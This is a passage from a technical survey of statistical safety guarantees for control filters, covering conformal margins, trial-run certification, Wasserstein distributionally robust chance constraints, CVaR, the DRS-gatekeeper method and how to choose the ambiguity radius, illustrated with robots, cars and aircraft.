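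A designer cannot continue this subdivision until every state has its own guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving this. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the result for a method that guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every state, whatever the distribution of the data. If states vary continuously, so that no exact state has positive probability, the method's margin in any given state must be infinite with probability at least 1 − α. A designer could get the same guarantee by ignoring the data and choosing an infinite margin at random with probability 1 − α.

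The proof compares the real world with a slightly altered one in which, with a tiny probability ε, a run starts in exactly state x and has an overrun of exactly y. Here x can be any state, and y can be enormous, say a kilometre. In the altered world, x has positive probability and always leads to y, so the method must give it a margin of at least y with probability 1 − α or more. But the probability that n recorded runs include no altered run is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. The data from the two worlds are then almost always the same, so the method must set margins just as large in the real one. Since y could be any number, the margin has to be infinite.

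The theorem applies to easy distributions as well as difficult ones, so infinite margins also occur in ordinary warehouses. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility in a different way. Any useful state-specific margin therefore requires an assumption beyond the data, such as that overruns change gradually with speed and position. Engineers often have physical grounds for such an assumption, but a small patch of oil would violate it.

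Colombo gives a tighter bound that uses the variance of coverage across situations, which helps with common situations more than with rare ones. Colombo estimates this variance at around 0.01 on four standard datasets, including images and aerofoil noise, with a 95 percent coverage target. If that value were exact, the tighter bound would guarantee at least 65 percent coverage in at least 90 percent of situations, while the simpler bound would guarantee only 50 percent. For 99 percent of situations, neither bound guarantees coverage above zero.

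### Risk over many decisions

If each of 1,000 independent decisions in a deployment fails with probability 0.1 percent, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0.1 percent, if all the failures occur together, to 100 percent, if no two failures occur in the same deployment. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), which studies chains of decisions by AI agents, finds that positive dependence between steps helps when every step must succeed. The same dependence would harm a system with redundant parts, which relies on those parts not failing together.

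Adding up the individual risks, as Strawn and colleagues did, works however the failures are related, but it soon requires more calibration data than is available. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a filter with two barrier conditions over 1,000 steps. To keep the total risk at 2 percent, each condition may fail at each step with probability at most 0.001 percent. With 2,000 calibration samples, the smallest risk that conformal prediction can certify is about 0.05 percent, which adds up to 100 percent over both conditions and all 1,000 steps. The paper estimates that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 samples, and treats its own results as a diagnostic check rather than a certificate for the whole run.

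*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) combines a two-level guarantee with a limit on accumulated risk. Its filter caps a car's acceleration to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, whose acceleration is the uncertain quantity. The paper sets the failure probability per step with the same compounding formula as Mestres and colleagues, and also divides β by the number of steps. This division seems unnecessary in cruise control, because the filter reuses one bound on the other vehicle's acceleration, and that bound is either large enough at every step or too small at every step.

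Of 10,000 simulated trials, each with new calibration data, 99.97 percent met the safety target, although the guarantee required only 85 percent. The filter permitted 5.90 m/s² more acceleration on average than a worst-case design. But Lee and colleagues assume that the leading vehicle's acceleration is independent from one step to the next. A real driver who is braking at one step will probably still be braking at the next, so the product of per-step probabilities may be inaccurate for real traffic.

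Scoring a complete deployment by its worst moment removes the need for that assumption, but it needs about as much data. Suppose a designer wants a 95 percent probability of no failure in 1,000 decisions, with β = 0.05. If the decisions are independent, each can have a failure probability of about 0.005 percent, and the exact method needs about 58,400 recorded decisions. Scoring whole deployments requires 59 deployments, or 59,000 decisions. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies this approach to complete runs of AI agents that call software tools.

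### Certifying the finished filter by trial runs

Engineers can also apply the binomial count to the finished system by running it many times and counting the accidents. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) do this for a switching filter in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*. In their simulation, a car must overtake a slower vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one.

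They first compute a conformal margin for a neural network that estimates the safety value. They take one state from each of 10,000 runs and score it by how much the network overestimated the safety that the backup policy achieved from that state. They then fix the filter, run it from N randomly drawn starting states and count the k runs in which the car crashes or leaves the road. According to their theorem, the probability of a safe run follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1.

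Without a filter, the nominal policy failed in 46 percent of 50 trials. Five filters, each built on a separately trained network, failed in 2 to 22 percent. A combined filter, which hands control to the backup policy of whichever network currently gives the highest calibrated safety value, failed in two trials (4 percent). For N = 50 and k = 2, the Beta distribution has a mean of about 94 percent and a 5th percentile of about 88 percent.

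The proof sets α to (k + 1)/(N + 1) after counting the failures, but conformal prediction requires the designer to choose α before seeing the calibration data. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, had already criticised this flaw in earlier work on safety. For example, a policy that fails half the time has a 1/4 chance of passing both of two trials, and the formula would then put its chance of a safe run at 2/3 or more.

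Coppola and Mazo recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for an unknown probability. Its lower limit is a percentile of the same Beta distribution, so 88 percent is still a lower limit on the policy's safety probability with 95 percent confidence. The mistake is to treat the Beta distribution as the distribution of that probability, which is fixed but unknown.

Trial runs test for harm directly, so they also catch a backup policy that fails or a sensor that misplaces an obstacle, provided the trials reproduce these faults. They require as much data as the exact method in the table. To certify 99.9 percent safety with 95 percent confidence, engineers need 2,995 runs without a failure. Trial runs also do not show how large the margin should be, and if engineers change the margin after a bad result, they need new trials.

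The starting states must come independently from the distribution the system will meet in deployment. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that their conformal margin may not satisfy the corresponding condition, because they collected its calibration data with a filter that switched at a threshold of zero, and the finished filter switches earlier. Testing the finished filter removes that mismatch. But they drew the starting positions and speeds uniformly from ranges they chose, so the certificate applies to that simulated traffic and would not carry over to a road where the other cars drive faster.

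## Wasserstein ambiguity sets and chance constraints

Conformal margins, binomial counts and trial runs all give guarantees for the distribution that produced the data. A distributionally robust chance constraint requires safety under every distribution close to a reference distribution, usually that of the recorded runs. The guarantee still holds on the polished floor or in the faster traffic if the new distribution is close enough. The strength of the guarantee depends on how the designer measures closeness. The filters described here all use the Wasserstein distance.

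### The cost of moving probability

Each of the warehouse robot's 99 recorded stops carries 1/99 of the total probability, placed at its overrun on a number line. Turning this distribution into another means moving some of that probability along the line. In *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) define the distance between the two distributions as the smallest possible sum of each amount of probability moved times the distance it travels.

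More formally, let X be a draw from distribution P and Y a draw from distribution Q. A coupling is any way of drawing X and Y together that leaves each with its own distribution. The average form of the Wasserstein distance is

W₁(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings, of the average of ‖X − Y‖,

and the worst-case form is

W∞(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings, of the largest ‖X − Y‖.

If a polished floor lengthens every overrun by 4 centimetres, every pile moves by that amount and both distances are 4 centimetres. If a patch of oil instead lengthens only the longest overrun, from 99 to 499 centimetres, the average movement is 400/99, or about 4 centimetres, but the largest is 400 centimetres.

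The ambiguity set contains every distribution within a distance ε, called the radius, of the reference distribution. With ε = 5 centimetres, a W₁ set contains both the polished floor and the oil patch, whereas a W∞ set contains only the polished floor.

Other measures of closeness suit recorded data less well. Chen and colleagues point out that a set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence contains only distributions that reweight values already on record. Such distributions could make a recorded overrun of 99 centimetres more common, but they could not include an unrecorded one of 101. Sets defined by a mean and a variance do not shrink to a single distribution, however much data the designer collects.

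### The margin under the worst distribution

Let P̂ be the reference distribution. The distributionally robust chance constraint is

P(safe) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution P with W(P, P̂) ≤ ε.

This is simple to satisfy for the robot's scores and a W∞ set. If a shift lengthens no overrun by more than η, a margin of 90 + η centimetres still covers at least 90 percent of the shifted stops. With η = 1 centimetre, the margin is 91 centimetres.

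With a W₁ set the designer has to find the worst distribution among infinitely many, but for a fixed margin it has a simple form. Chen and colleagues think of the radius as a budget. The cheapest way to make stops unsafe is to move those already closest to the margin just far enough to reach it, and the worst distribution does this until the budget runs out. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, state the resulting test. The constraint holds exactly when

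(1/n) × (the sum of the distances from the αn closest runs to the unsafe region) ≥ ε.

A run already in the unsafe region has distance zero, and if αn is not a whole number, the last run counts in part.

For the robot, αn = 9.9, so the sum covers the nine longest overruns and nine tenths of the tenth longest. If r is at least 99 centimetres, the sum is 9.9r − 936. With ε = 1 centimetre, the sum must reach 99, which gives r = 104.5 centimetres.

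The W₁ margin is much larger than the W∞ margin of 91 centimetres, although both sets have a radius of 1 centimetre. An average movement of 1 centimetre over all stops is enough to move the worst tenth of them by 10 centimetres each. In general, each unit of W₁ radius can add 1/α units to the margin. At a failure probability of 0.1 percent, a radius of 1 centimetre could add 10 metres, which would leave the robot almost unable to move. The larger W₁ margin protects against changes concentrated in a few runs, such as the oil patch. Both guarantees require the true distribution to lie inside the set, so the radius must also cover the sampling error of 99 stops, as the next section explains.

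### Why choosing an action is hard

So far the margin has depended only on recorded scores, so the designer could compute it once by sorting them. Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, keep this advantage in a barrier filter by assuming that the action does not affect the random disturbance. The filter can then compute the relevant quantiles before it chooses the action.

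In other filters, the effect of an action on safety depends on the uncertain quantity. If a robot's estimate of an obstacle's position is uncertain, the direction away from the obstacle is uncertain too, so each action is safe for some possible positions and unsafe for others. Choosing an action in effect determines which positions the filter leaves unprotected.

Suppose a vehicle has ten equally likely estimates of an obstacle's position. For one position, the vehicle is safe only if it steers at least 1 degree to the right. For another, it must steer at least 1 degree to the left, and for the other eight, any angle is safe. With α = 0.1, the vehicle may leave one position unprotected. Steering 1 degree in either direction satisfies this constraint, but driving straight ahead, halfway between the two, leaves two positions unprotected. The permitted actions therefore do not form a convex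 set, which would contain every point between any two of its members, and fast optimisation methods rely on convexity.

With 99 samples and α = 0.1, a filter may leave nine samples unprotected, which can be chosen in about 1.7 trillion ways. Chen and colleagues (2018) note that the problem is NP-hard even when the Wasserstein radius is zero. They and *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (2018) independently derive exact reformulations of the robust problem that use binary variables to mark the unprotected samples. Standard software can solve these, but large problems become impractical to solve, and a filter may have only 20 milliseconds to respond.

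### Conditional value-at-risk

The usual way to recover a convex problem is to constrain the average of the worst outcomes. Let the loss Z be the amount by which an action violates the safety condition, so a negative loss means the action is safe with a margin. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The (1 − α)-quantile of the loss is the smallest loss in that fraction, so it cannot exceed the average. If the CVaR is zero or less, the quantile is too, and the chance constraint holds.

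A formula that Long, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments*, use in an equivalent form makes the CVaR practical to compute:

CVaR(Z) = the minimum over t of { t + (1/α) × the average of max(Z − t, 0) }.

If the loss is linear in the action, the expression in braces is convex, so a solver can optimize t and the action together.

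The convex CVaR condition rejects some safe actions. In the steering example, the worst tenth of the outcomes is the single worst position. Steering right violates the condition for the left-hand position by 2 degrees, steering left does the same for the right-hand one, and driving straight violates both by 1 degree. No angle brings the CVaR down to zero, so a CVaR filter permits no action, although the chance constraint allows many.

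For the robot's stops, the CVaR of the overrun is the average of the worst 9.9 scores, or 94.5 centimetres, compared with a quantile of 90. Chen and colleagues (2022) show that the robust version differs from the exact test only in how it treats runs already in the unsafe region. Such a run contributes a negative distance, equal in size to its depth inside the region, instead of zero, so one very bad run can increase the margin considerably. The table gives the robot's margin in centimetres for α = 0.1, first for the original 99 stops and then with the longest overrun changed from 99 to 500 centimetres.

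| Recorded stops | 0.9-quantile | W∞, radius 1 | W₁, radius 1, exact | W₁, radius 1, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 91 | 104.5 | 104.5 |
| Longest stop 500 cm | 90 | 91 | 105.2 | 145.1 |

For the original stops, the CVaR version needs no extra margin, because 104.5 centimetres already exceeds every recorded overrun. With the long slide, it adds 40 centimetres. A longer slide would add more without limit, while the exact margin would stay at 105.2 centimetres. Chen and colleagues prove that the CVaR is the best convex approximation among those that treat all samples alike, but also that it can be arbitrarily far from the exact solution. Teuwen and colleagues describe CVaR-based filters as prone to excess caution. That caution is sometimes useful, because a chance constraint treats a slide of five metres and one of 106 centimetres as equally bad. A designer who cares about the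 severity of a crash may prefer the CVaR for its own sake.

### Early distributionally robust barrier filters

Chriat and Sun (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use the worst-case CVaR in a barrier filter. They credit Long and co-authors with applying the CVaR to the barrier inequality, but they apply it to the barrier function first. They compute the worst-case CVaR of the safety violation at the current state, use this value as a new barrier function, and require the filter to keep it within the safe range. This is closer to what a designer wants, because the inequality then constrains the risk estimate itself. The filter needs the derivative of an optimisation problem's solution with respect to the state, which they compute with software that differentiates through convex programs.

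Their simplifications remove most of the difficulty but also much of the robustness. They assume that the noise is a single number added to the barrier function. Adding a known quantity to a random one shifts its CVaR by that quantity, so the new barrier function is the old one plus a constant, and the method reduces to an ordinary barrier filter with a fixed margin. They also hold constant a multiplier that should be optimised, which drops the term containing the radius. In their simulations, the margin is the largest sampled noise value, regardless of the radius or the failure probability.

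In the simulations, a car and a small drone pass obstacles with noisy edges. They cross the noisy zone under the ordinary barrier filter and stay clear of it under the robust one. The results are plotted paths without failure rates, so they show that a margin makes the filter more cautious but do not measure how well it protects against distribution shift.

A companion paper, *Distributionally Safe Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainty* (Chriat and Sun, 2023), filters the actions of a learned policy by requiring that the barrier condition hold on average under the worst distribution in the set. This requirement is easier to compute than a chance constraint, but much weaker. If half the outcomes satisfy the condition by 2 units and the other half violate it by 1, the average is 0.5, which meets the requirement even though the condition fails half the time.

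### A barrier filter that works from sensor readings

Long and colleagues apply the CVaR to a wheeled robot that navigates among obstacles using LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers. The barrier function h is the distance from the robot's body to the nearest obstacle. It is known only approximately because the laser readings and the robot's position estimate contain errors.

They collect everything uncertain into one vector, ξ. It contains the rates at which h changes with the robot's forward speed and with its turning speed, the term γh from the barrier inequality, and the rate at which h changes because obstacles are moving. The barrier inequality then becomes c(u, ξ) ≥ 0, where c is a weighted sum of the entries of ξ and the weights are the components of the action u and some ones. Each laser point provides a sample ξᵢ. In the notation used here, the filter chooses the action closest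 to the proposed one that satisfies

the average of the lowest fraction α of the values c(u, ξᵢ) ≥ (ε/α) × max(1, ‖u‖∞),

where ‖u‖∞ is the size of the largest component of the action. It also tries to follow a planned path, but gives this up when it conflicts with safety.

The left side is the CVaR of the violation with its sign reversed. The right side is a margin that contains the same factor ε/α as the robot's stopping margin. The margin also grows with the action, because an error in the direction of an obstacle matters more at higher speed. This growth is slight in the experiments, since the speed limits of 1.2 metres per second and 1 radian per second keep the last factor between 1 and 1.2.

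The condition is a set of linear inequalities, so the filter is still a quadratic program. It takes 7.3 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary barrier filter. That is fast enough for the robot's 50 decisions per second.

In theory, the inequality holds at a given moment with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − β). This requires random samples from the true distribution, a distribution in which very large errors are extremely rare, and a radius large enough for the ambiguity set to contain that distribution with probability 1 − β. The experiments do not satisfy the first condition, because the filter uses only the five laser points where the barrier condition is closest to failing. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of five points is half a point, so the average on the left side of the inequality is the value at the worst point. The filter therefore requires the most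 dangerous of the five points to satisfy the barrier condition with a margin of ten times the radius or slightly more. This rule is sensible and cautious, but α can no longer be interpreted as a probability.

Long and colleagues tested a robust filter using this rule against an ordinary barrier filter that used the closest laser point without a margin, and a filter that built a statistical map of its surroundings. They ran 1,000 simulated trips with each filter at each noise level. At the highest level, the robust filter collided in 1.8 percent of trips, the ordinary one in 58.3 percent and the map-based one in 22.0 percent. The map-based filter also got stuck in 65.4 percent of trips, often because no action satisfied its constraints, compared with 6.6 percent for the robust filter. Among simulated pedestrians, the robust filter reached the goal safely in 93.2 percent of trips and collided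 in 1.7 percent, while the ordinary filter collided in 29.8 percent.

A real robot then drove through a laboratory with randomly placed obstacles and three walking people. It made 50 trips with each of three body shapes and never collided, but it got stuck in 16 and 10 percent of trips with the two larger shapes. With no collisions in 50 trips, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the collision rate for each shape is still nearly 6 percent.

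These results are good evidence that the filter tolerates noisy sensors, but weaker evidence for the distributional theory, because neither competitor was an ordinary barrier filter with a hand-tuned margin. Long and colleagues suggest tuning the radius and α to control how conservative the filter is, which in practice is similar to tuning a margin by hand. The filter also requires obstacles slow enough for the robot to avoid and a model in which the action enters linearly.

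### DRS-gatekeeper: certifying a switch by simulation

DRS-gatekeeper, the switching filter by Cherenson and colleagues from the first section, uses neither the CVaR nor the linear model. It tests many candidate times for handing over to the backup policy and certifies the plan for each one with ordinary simulations, with noise drawn from a single nominal distribution. It obtains robustness by making the definition of failure stricter.

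Each simulated run receives a safety value H. This is the lowest value of the distance to the unsafe region during the run or, if smaller, a number that shows whether the run ends inside a set where the backup policy can keep the system. A negative H means that the plan failed. The method also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that changing the noise in a run by a distance d changes H by at most L × d. At each step the filter does the following:

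1. Simulate N runs for each candidate switching time, drawing the noise from the nominal distribution.
2. Count a run as failed if H ≤ Lε, where ε is the W∞ radius.
3. Compute an upper confidence limit on the probability of such a failure, using the same binomial calculation as the Clopper–Pearson interval.
4. Accept the candidate if this limit is below the permitted failure probability.
5. Follow the plan with the latest accepted switching time. If there is none, keep the switching time from the previous step.

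The permitted probability in step 4 is a little below α because the backup policy may itself fail later. If the probability that it fails to keep the system in its safe set is at most a, the permitted probability is (α − a)/(1 − a).

The stricter count in step 2 protects against every distribution in the ambiguity set. For any noise distribution in the set, the definition of W∞ lets us pair its draws with draws from the nominal distribution so that paired draws are at most ε apart. If a draw from the first distribution makes the plan fail, its H is negative. Its partner's H is at most Lε higher, so the filter would count the partner as failed. Since every real failure is paired with a counted one, the probability of failure under the new distribution cannot exceed the probability of a counted failure under the nominal one. This bound holds for the whole set, so there is no need to search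 for the worst distribution.

Lε is the furthest that a change in the noise can move the safety value, so it serves the same purpose as the η that the warehouse engineers added to their margin for a bounded shift. The proof requires the worst-case form of the distance because a W₁ set allows a small share of draws to move arbitrarily far. The proof also treats every change in the noise as if it pushed the system directly towards danger, so the filter may be more cautious than necessary when most changes are harmless.

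### How DRS-gatekeeper performed

The main test used a simulated vehicle that had to pass two round obstacles. It could not drive slower than 9 metres per second, so its backup policy turned away from the nearest obstacle and drove in circles. Cherenson and colleagues first checked the theorem at a guaranteed confidence of 90 percent. They ran the filter 100 times for each setting and used 10,000 further simulations to estimate the true failure probability of each plan it chose. The plans met the target failure probability in 94 to 100 percent of runs.

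They then compared the methods on complete drives from 25 random starting positions, with α = 0.1. DRS-gatekeeper was safe in 96 percent of the drives. Wasserstein tube control, which plans a path surrounded by a buffer derived from the ambiguity set, was safe in 28 percent. The sensor-based barrier filter of Long and colleagues and an earlier gatekeeper without the stricter failure count were each safe in 16 percent.

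The gap is far too large to be luck, although 24 safe drives out of 25 establish only that the safety rate is at least about 82 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Some of the gap arises because the researchers counted a drive with the barrier filter or tube control as unsafe if the solver found no permitted action, even if the vehicle had not hit anything. Tube control also had to use a linear approximation of the vehicle. It is fair to conclude that the filter with a backup policy had an action to take when its constraints became impossible to satisfy, and the other two methods did not. DRS-gatekeeper took about 20 milliseconds per decision, compared with more than 7 seconds for tube control.

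A further experiment varied α. At α = 0.01, the vehicle always used the backup policy and never reached its goal. With the parameter a set to half of α, the permitted failure probability was 0.50 percent. The filter tested 50 switching times with 1,000 simulations each and required 99 percent confidence in all 50 results together. Even 1,000 simulations without a failure give an upper limit of 0.85 percent on the failure probability, so no plan could pass. About 1,700 simulations without a failure per candidate would have been enough. A designer should make this calculation before deployment, because too few samples can make the filter look very cautious.

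At α = 0.05 the vehicle did reach its goal, but only 88 percent of complete drives were safe. The theorem covers one decision at a time, and risk accumulates over the many decisions in a drive, so this result is consistent with it. In a second batch with the same α and radius, 92 percent of drives were safe, a difference of one drive in 25. Raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.5 left the safety rate at 96 percent but increased the average time to the goal from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds, so the extra caution had no visible benefit in this comparison.

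The vehicle tests guaranteed the method's central assumption, that the true noise distribution lies within the ambiguity set. Cherenson and colleagues generated the true noise first, then moved each sample by exactly the radius to create the nominal distribution, so the filter used the correct radius. The tests show that the method works in that case, but they did not cover a radius that is too small.

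Two further simulations used more realistic errors, taken from the differences between a simple model and a detailed simulator. A racing car completed 92 percent of 50 half laps safely with the filter and 76 percent without it. The filter called the backup policy only 2.3 percent of the time. An F-16 fighter jet flying low through a narrow canyon was safe in 88 percent of 50 flights with the filter, compared with 40 percent with its tracking controller alone.

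Neither the car nor the jet had a verified backup policy. The car's backup was a slow controller that followed the middle of the track, and the jet's was a climb out of the canyon, both designed by hand. Without verification, the guarantee for each decision covers only the simulated period, which was half a second for the car and 3.3 seconds for the jet. The car's target speed was 55 metres per second, and its backup policy's was 6. Braking from one to the other takes more than two seconds, so the simulations ended long before the backup policy had slowed the car and could not show whether it would stay on the track. The researchers also chose a single Lipschitz constant for all states of each vehicle, and based the car's on 100 recorded laps. The improvements in safety are large, but they were measured in these simulators, and the theorem does not extend them to a real car or aircraft.

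## What the ambiguity radius has to cover

An ambiguity set protects a filter only if it contains the deployment distribution. If the set is centred on n recorded runs, its radius has to cover both the sampling error between those runs and the distribution that produced them, and any shift from that distribution to the one in deployment. If the sampling error is at most θ and the shift is at most η, then by the triangle inequality the deployment distribution is within θ + η of the recorded runs, so a radius of θ + η is enough.

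More calibration data reduce θ but not η. Suppose the warehouse polishes its floor after the engineers have recorded their 99 stops. Another thousand stops on the unpolished floor would improve the estimate of how the robot stopped there, but would not help the engineers predict the effect of the polish. A designer who computes the radius from the sample size alone is in effect assuming that η is zero.

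### Sampling error in a single score

For the W∞ distance, which limits how far any probability may move, Long and colleagues give this formula in their comparison of conformal and robust methods:

θ = (1/m) × √(ln(2/β) / (2n)).

Here m is a lower bound on the scores' probability density over their whole range, which must be a bounded interval. With this θ, the ambiguity set contains the true distribution for all but a fraction β of calibration sets.

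The square root comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For all but a fraction β of calibration sets, the share of recorded scores at or below every value is within √(ln(2/β)/(2n)) of the true probability. Dividing by the density converts this error in probability into an error in distance. An error of 10 percentage points moves a quantile by 10 centimetres where the density is 1 per metre, and by 1 metre where the density is 0.1 per metre. The W∞ distance is the furthest that any quantile moves, so the formula has to use the lowest density in the range.

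For the warehouse robot, m is 1 per metre. With n = 99 stops and β = 0.05, θ is about 0.14 metres and the margin is about 1.04 metres, which exceeds the largest possible overrun of one metre. The exact conformal method gives a margin of 0.95 metres from the same stops and does not require m. It would typically take about 185 stops to bring the robust margin below one metre, and 738 to reduce θ to five centimetres.

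Knowing m also limits how long an overrun can be. A density of at least 1 per metre cannot extend over more than one metre, or the total probability would exceed 1. The shortest recorded overrun is 1 centimetre, so the longest possible one is 1.01 metres. Engineers who know m well enough to use the formula can therefore choose a smaller margin that never fails.

Rare long slides make the formula useless. Suppose 0.1% of stops slide between one and five metres, with every distance in that range equally likely. The density there is 0.00025 per metre, and θ, which depends on the lowest density anywhere, rises to 546 metres. The conformal margin hardly changes because it depends on the density near the 0.9-quantile.

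### Many uncertain quantities

A filter that optimises over actions often needs the distribution of the disturbances themselves, because each action turns the same disturbances into a different outcome. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, give a radius for d uncertain quantities under the W₁ distance, which measures average movement:

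θ = ( ln(c₁/β) / (c₂n) )^(1/max(d, 2)).

The formula applies once n is at least ln(c₁/β)/c₂, with a slightly different version for d = 2. It requires light tails, meaning very large disturbances are extremely rare. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails of the unknown distribution, and the theorem does not give their values, so a designer cannot calculate θ from the theorem alone.

Because of the exponent, halving θ takes four times as many runs when d = 1, but 1,024 times as many when d = 10. The underlying bound comes from *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013), which also shows that no formula can avoid this slow rate in general. Its example is a uniform distribution over a d-dimensional cube. If the cube is divided into n equal cells and n points are drawn at random, more than a third of the cells stay empty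 on average when n is large. Each empty cell's probability has to come from points outside it, so a fixed share of all the probability must move a distance comparable to the width of a cell. That width is proportional to n^(−1/d), and *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) confirms this rate for W₁. With d = 100, going from a thousand runs to a million reduces n^(−1/d) only from 0.93 to 0.87.

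Planning over a long horizon produces dimensions of this size because each step adds its own disturbances. In the vehicle tests of DRS-gatekeeper, Cherenson and colleagues used four disturbances per step over 100 steps, plus six numbers for the obstacles, for a total of 406 uncertain quantities. By the formula, halving the radius would take about 10¹²² times as many runs. The filter uses the W∞ distance, which is never smaller than W₁, so its radius would be at least as hard to estimate. Cherenson and colleagues instead assume the designer knows the radius.

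The problem is milder when a few unknowns drive all the disturbances. If floor friction determined all 400 disturbances in a run, and they changed smoothly with it, θ would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for a single quantity. Scoring each run by one number also reduces the dimension to one, regardless of the run's length. But those scores describe the policy that produced them, whereas a distribution of disturbances can be used for many candidate actions.

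*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that the performance guarantee holds if the worst average loss over the ambiguity set is at least as large as the true average loss. A set that contains the true distribution meets this condition, but containment isn't necessary, so a designer may not need it. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves that a radius of order 1/√n is enough to bound the true average loss in this way for many problems, up to a much smaller remainder.

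The reason is easiest to see for one fixed action. Each run then gives a single loss, and the average of n losses has an error of order 1/√n, whatever the number of disturbances behind each one. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of disturbance. Gao's bound then says that, for all but a fraction β of data sets,

true average loss ≤ recorded average loss + L × √(τ ln(1/β) / n),

where τ describes the spread of the disturbances. If they stay within a region of diameter D, τ = 2D² is large enough. A W₁ radius of θ can raise the average loss by at most Lθ, and often by exactly that much, so the square root can serve as the radius.

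To choose among K actions, the designer needs the bound to hold for all of them at once, and so replaces ln(1/β) with ln(K/β). With β = 0.05, going from one action to a thousand multiplies the radius by only 1.8. For a continuous range of actions, Gao uses measures of how varied the possible losses are.

These results do not apply directly to a chance constraint, because its loss jumps from 0 to 1 when a run becomes unsafe and so has no finite L. The results fit the conditional value-at-risk better because its loss changes gradually, though its L contains a factor of 1/α. Gao also requires tails about as light as a Gaussian's.

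### The same number under different distances

With a W₁ radius of 0.02 metres, 10 percent of runs can worsen by 0.20 metres, whereas a W∞ radius of the same size limits the worsening in every run to 0.02 metres.

For a vector of disturbances, the radius needed also depends on the horizon. Under the Euclidean norm, an error of 0.005 in each of 400 disturbances gives a total distance of 0.1. If the horizon doubles and the radius stays the same, the filter can tolerate less steady error at each step.

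The useful radius also varies with the score, so a designer cannot copy a radius from one application to another. In experiments by Long and colleagues, W∞ radii of 0.02 to 0.03 worked reasonably well for an image classifier. A language model answering multiple-choice questions needed only 0.002 to 0.003, although the score was defined the same way in both tasks.

### Tuned radii

Designers rarely know m, c₁ or c₂, so most tune the radius. Gao notes that they often use cross-validation, which means testing several values on data held back from the fitting. Cherenson and colleagues say a designer who does not know the radius can treat it as a tuning parameter. They set it to 0.25 for their racing car and 1.0 for their fighter jet without deriving either from a concentration bound.

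The main objection to tuning is that it gives up the guarantee for the true distribution, as Long and colleagues acknowledge. With a radius of five centimetres, the filter is robust to every distribution within five centimetres of the recorded one, but the engineers do not know whether their warehouse's distribution is within that radius.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic difficulty. The distribution of a moving system's state changes from moment to moment, and a controller sees only one sample from it each time, so formulas that set the radius from the number of samples give no usable value. This difficulty is less serious for events that engineers can repeat under the same conditions, such as emergency stops.

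Validation on fresh runs can restore part of the guarantee. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, engineers could tune the radius on some runs, fix it, and then accept the margin if 29 new runs all stay within it. But if the margin applies to a single score, they could compute it directly from the new scores. Validation is more useful when the radius affects which action the filter chooses, because engineers cannot then replace the radius by sorting scores. In either case, they cannot establish from runs on the old floor that η is large enough for the polished one.

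Long and colleagues suggest using the conformal correction as a starting point for tuning the radius. For the robot, the exact conformal margin is five centimetres above the ordinary quantile, so five centimetres is a sensible first value. The conformal calculation controls only one quantile, but the W∞ distance depends on all of them, so this value is not a certified radius.

A designer can set the radius from known physical limits, without any samples. Gahlawat and colleagues assume known bounds on the unknown parts of a system's dynamics and on how quickly those parts vary with the state. They also assume that the unknown parts act through the same channels as the control input. An adaptive controller runs alongside the planned control and counteracts the unknown parts. Under these assumptions, it keeps the distribution of the true state within a certified Wasserstein distance of the distribution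 that the known model predicts, and the planner uses that distance as its radius. The designer still has to know some constants, but an engineer is more likely to know a limit on an unmodelled force than the lowest density of an unknown distribution.

The same reasoning can give η for the robot. If tests show that the polish lengthens any slide by at most 5 percent, and no slide on the old floor is longer than two metres, then η is 10 centimetres.

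Designers can also update the ambiguity set as data arrive. *Data-driven ambiguity sets with probabilistic guarantees for dynamic processes* (Boskos, Cortés and Martínez, 2019) uses a model of the dynamics to carry old samples forward to the present. It gives conditions under which the set shrinks as data accumulate, provided the model is exact. If the model has errors or unknown disturbances act on the system, it determines how much of the history a designer can use and still guarantee a smaller set.

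Including older data can enlarge the radius. Suppose the robot records one stop a day and wear changes any overrun by at most a millimetre a day, with m still 1 per metre. If the engineers use the last k stops, sampling error contributes 1.36/√k metres to the radius and wear contributes up to 0.001k metres. The total is smallest at 77 stops, where it is about 23 centimetres. With a full year of stops, it would be about 44 centimetres.

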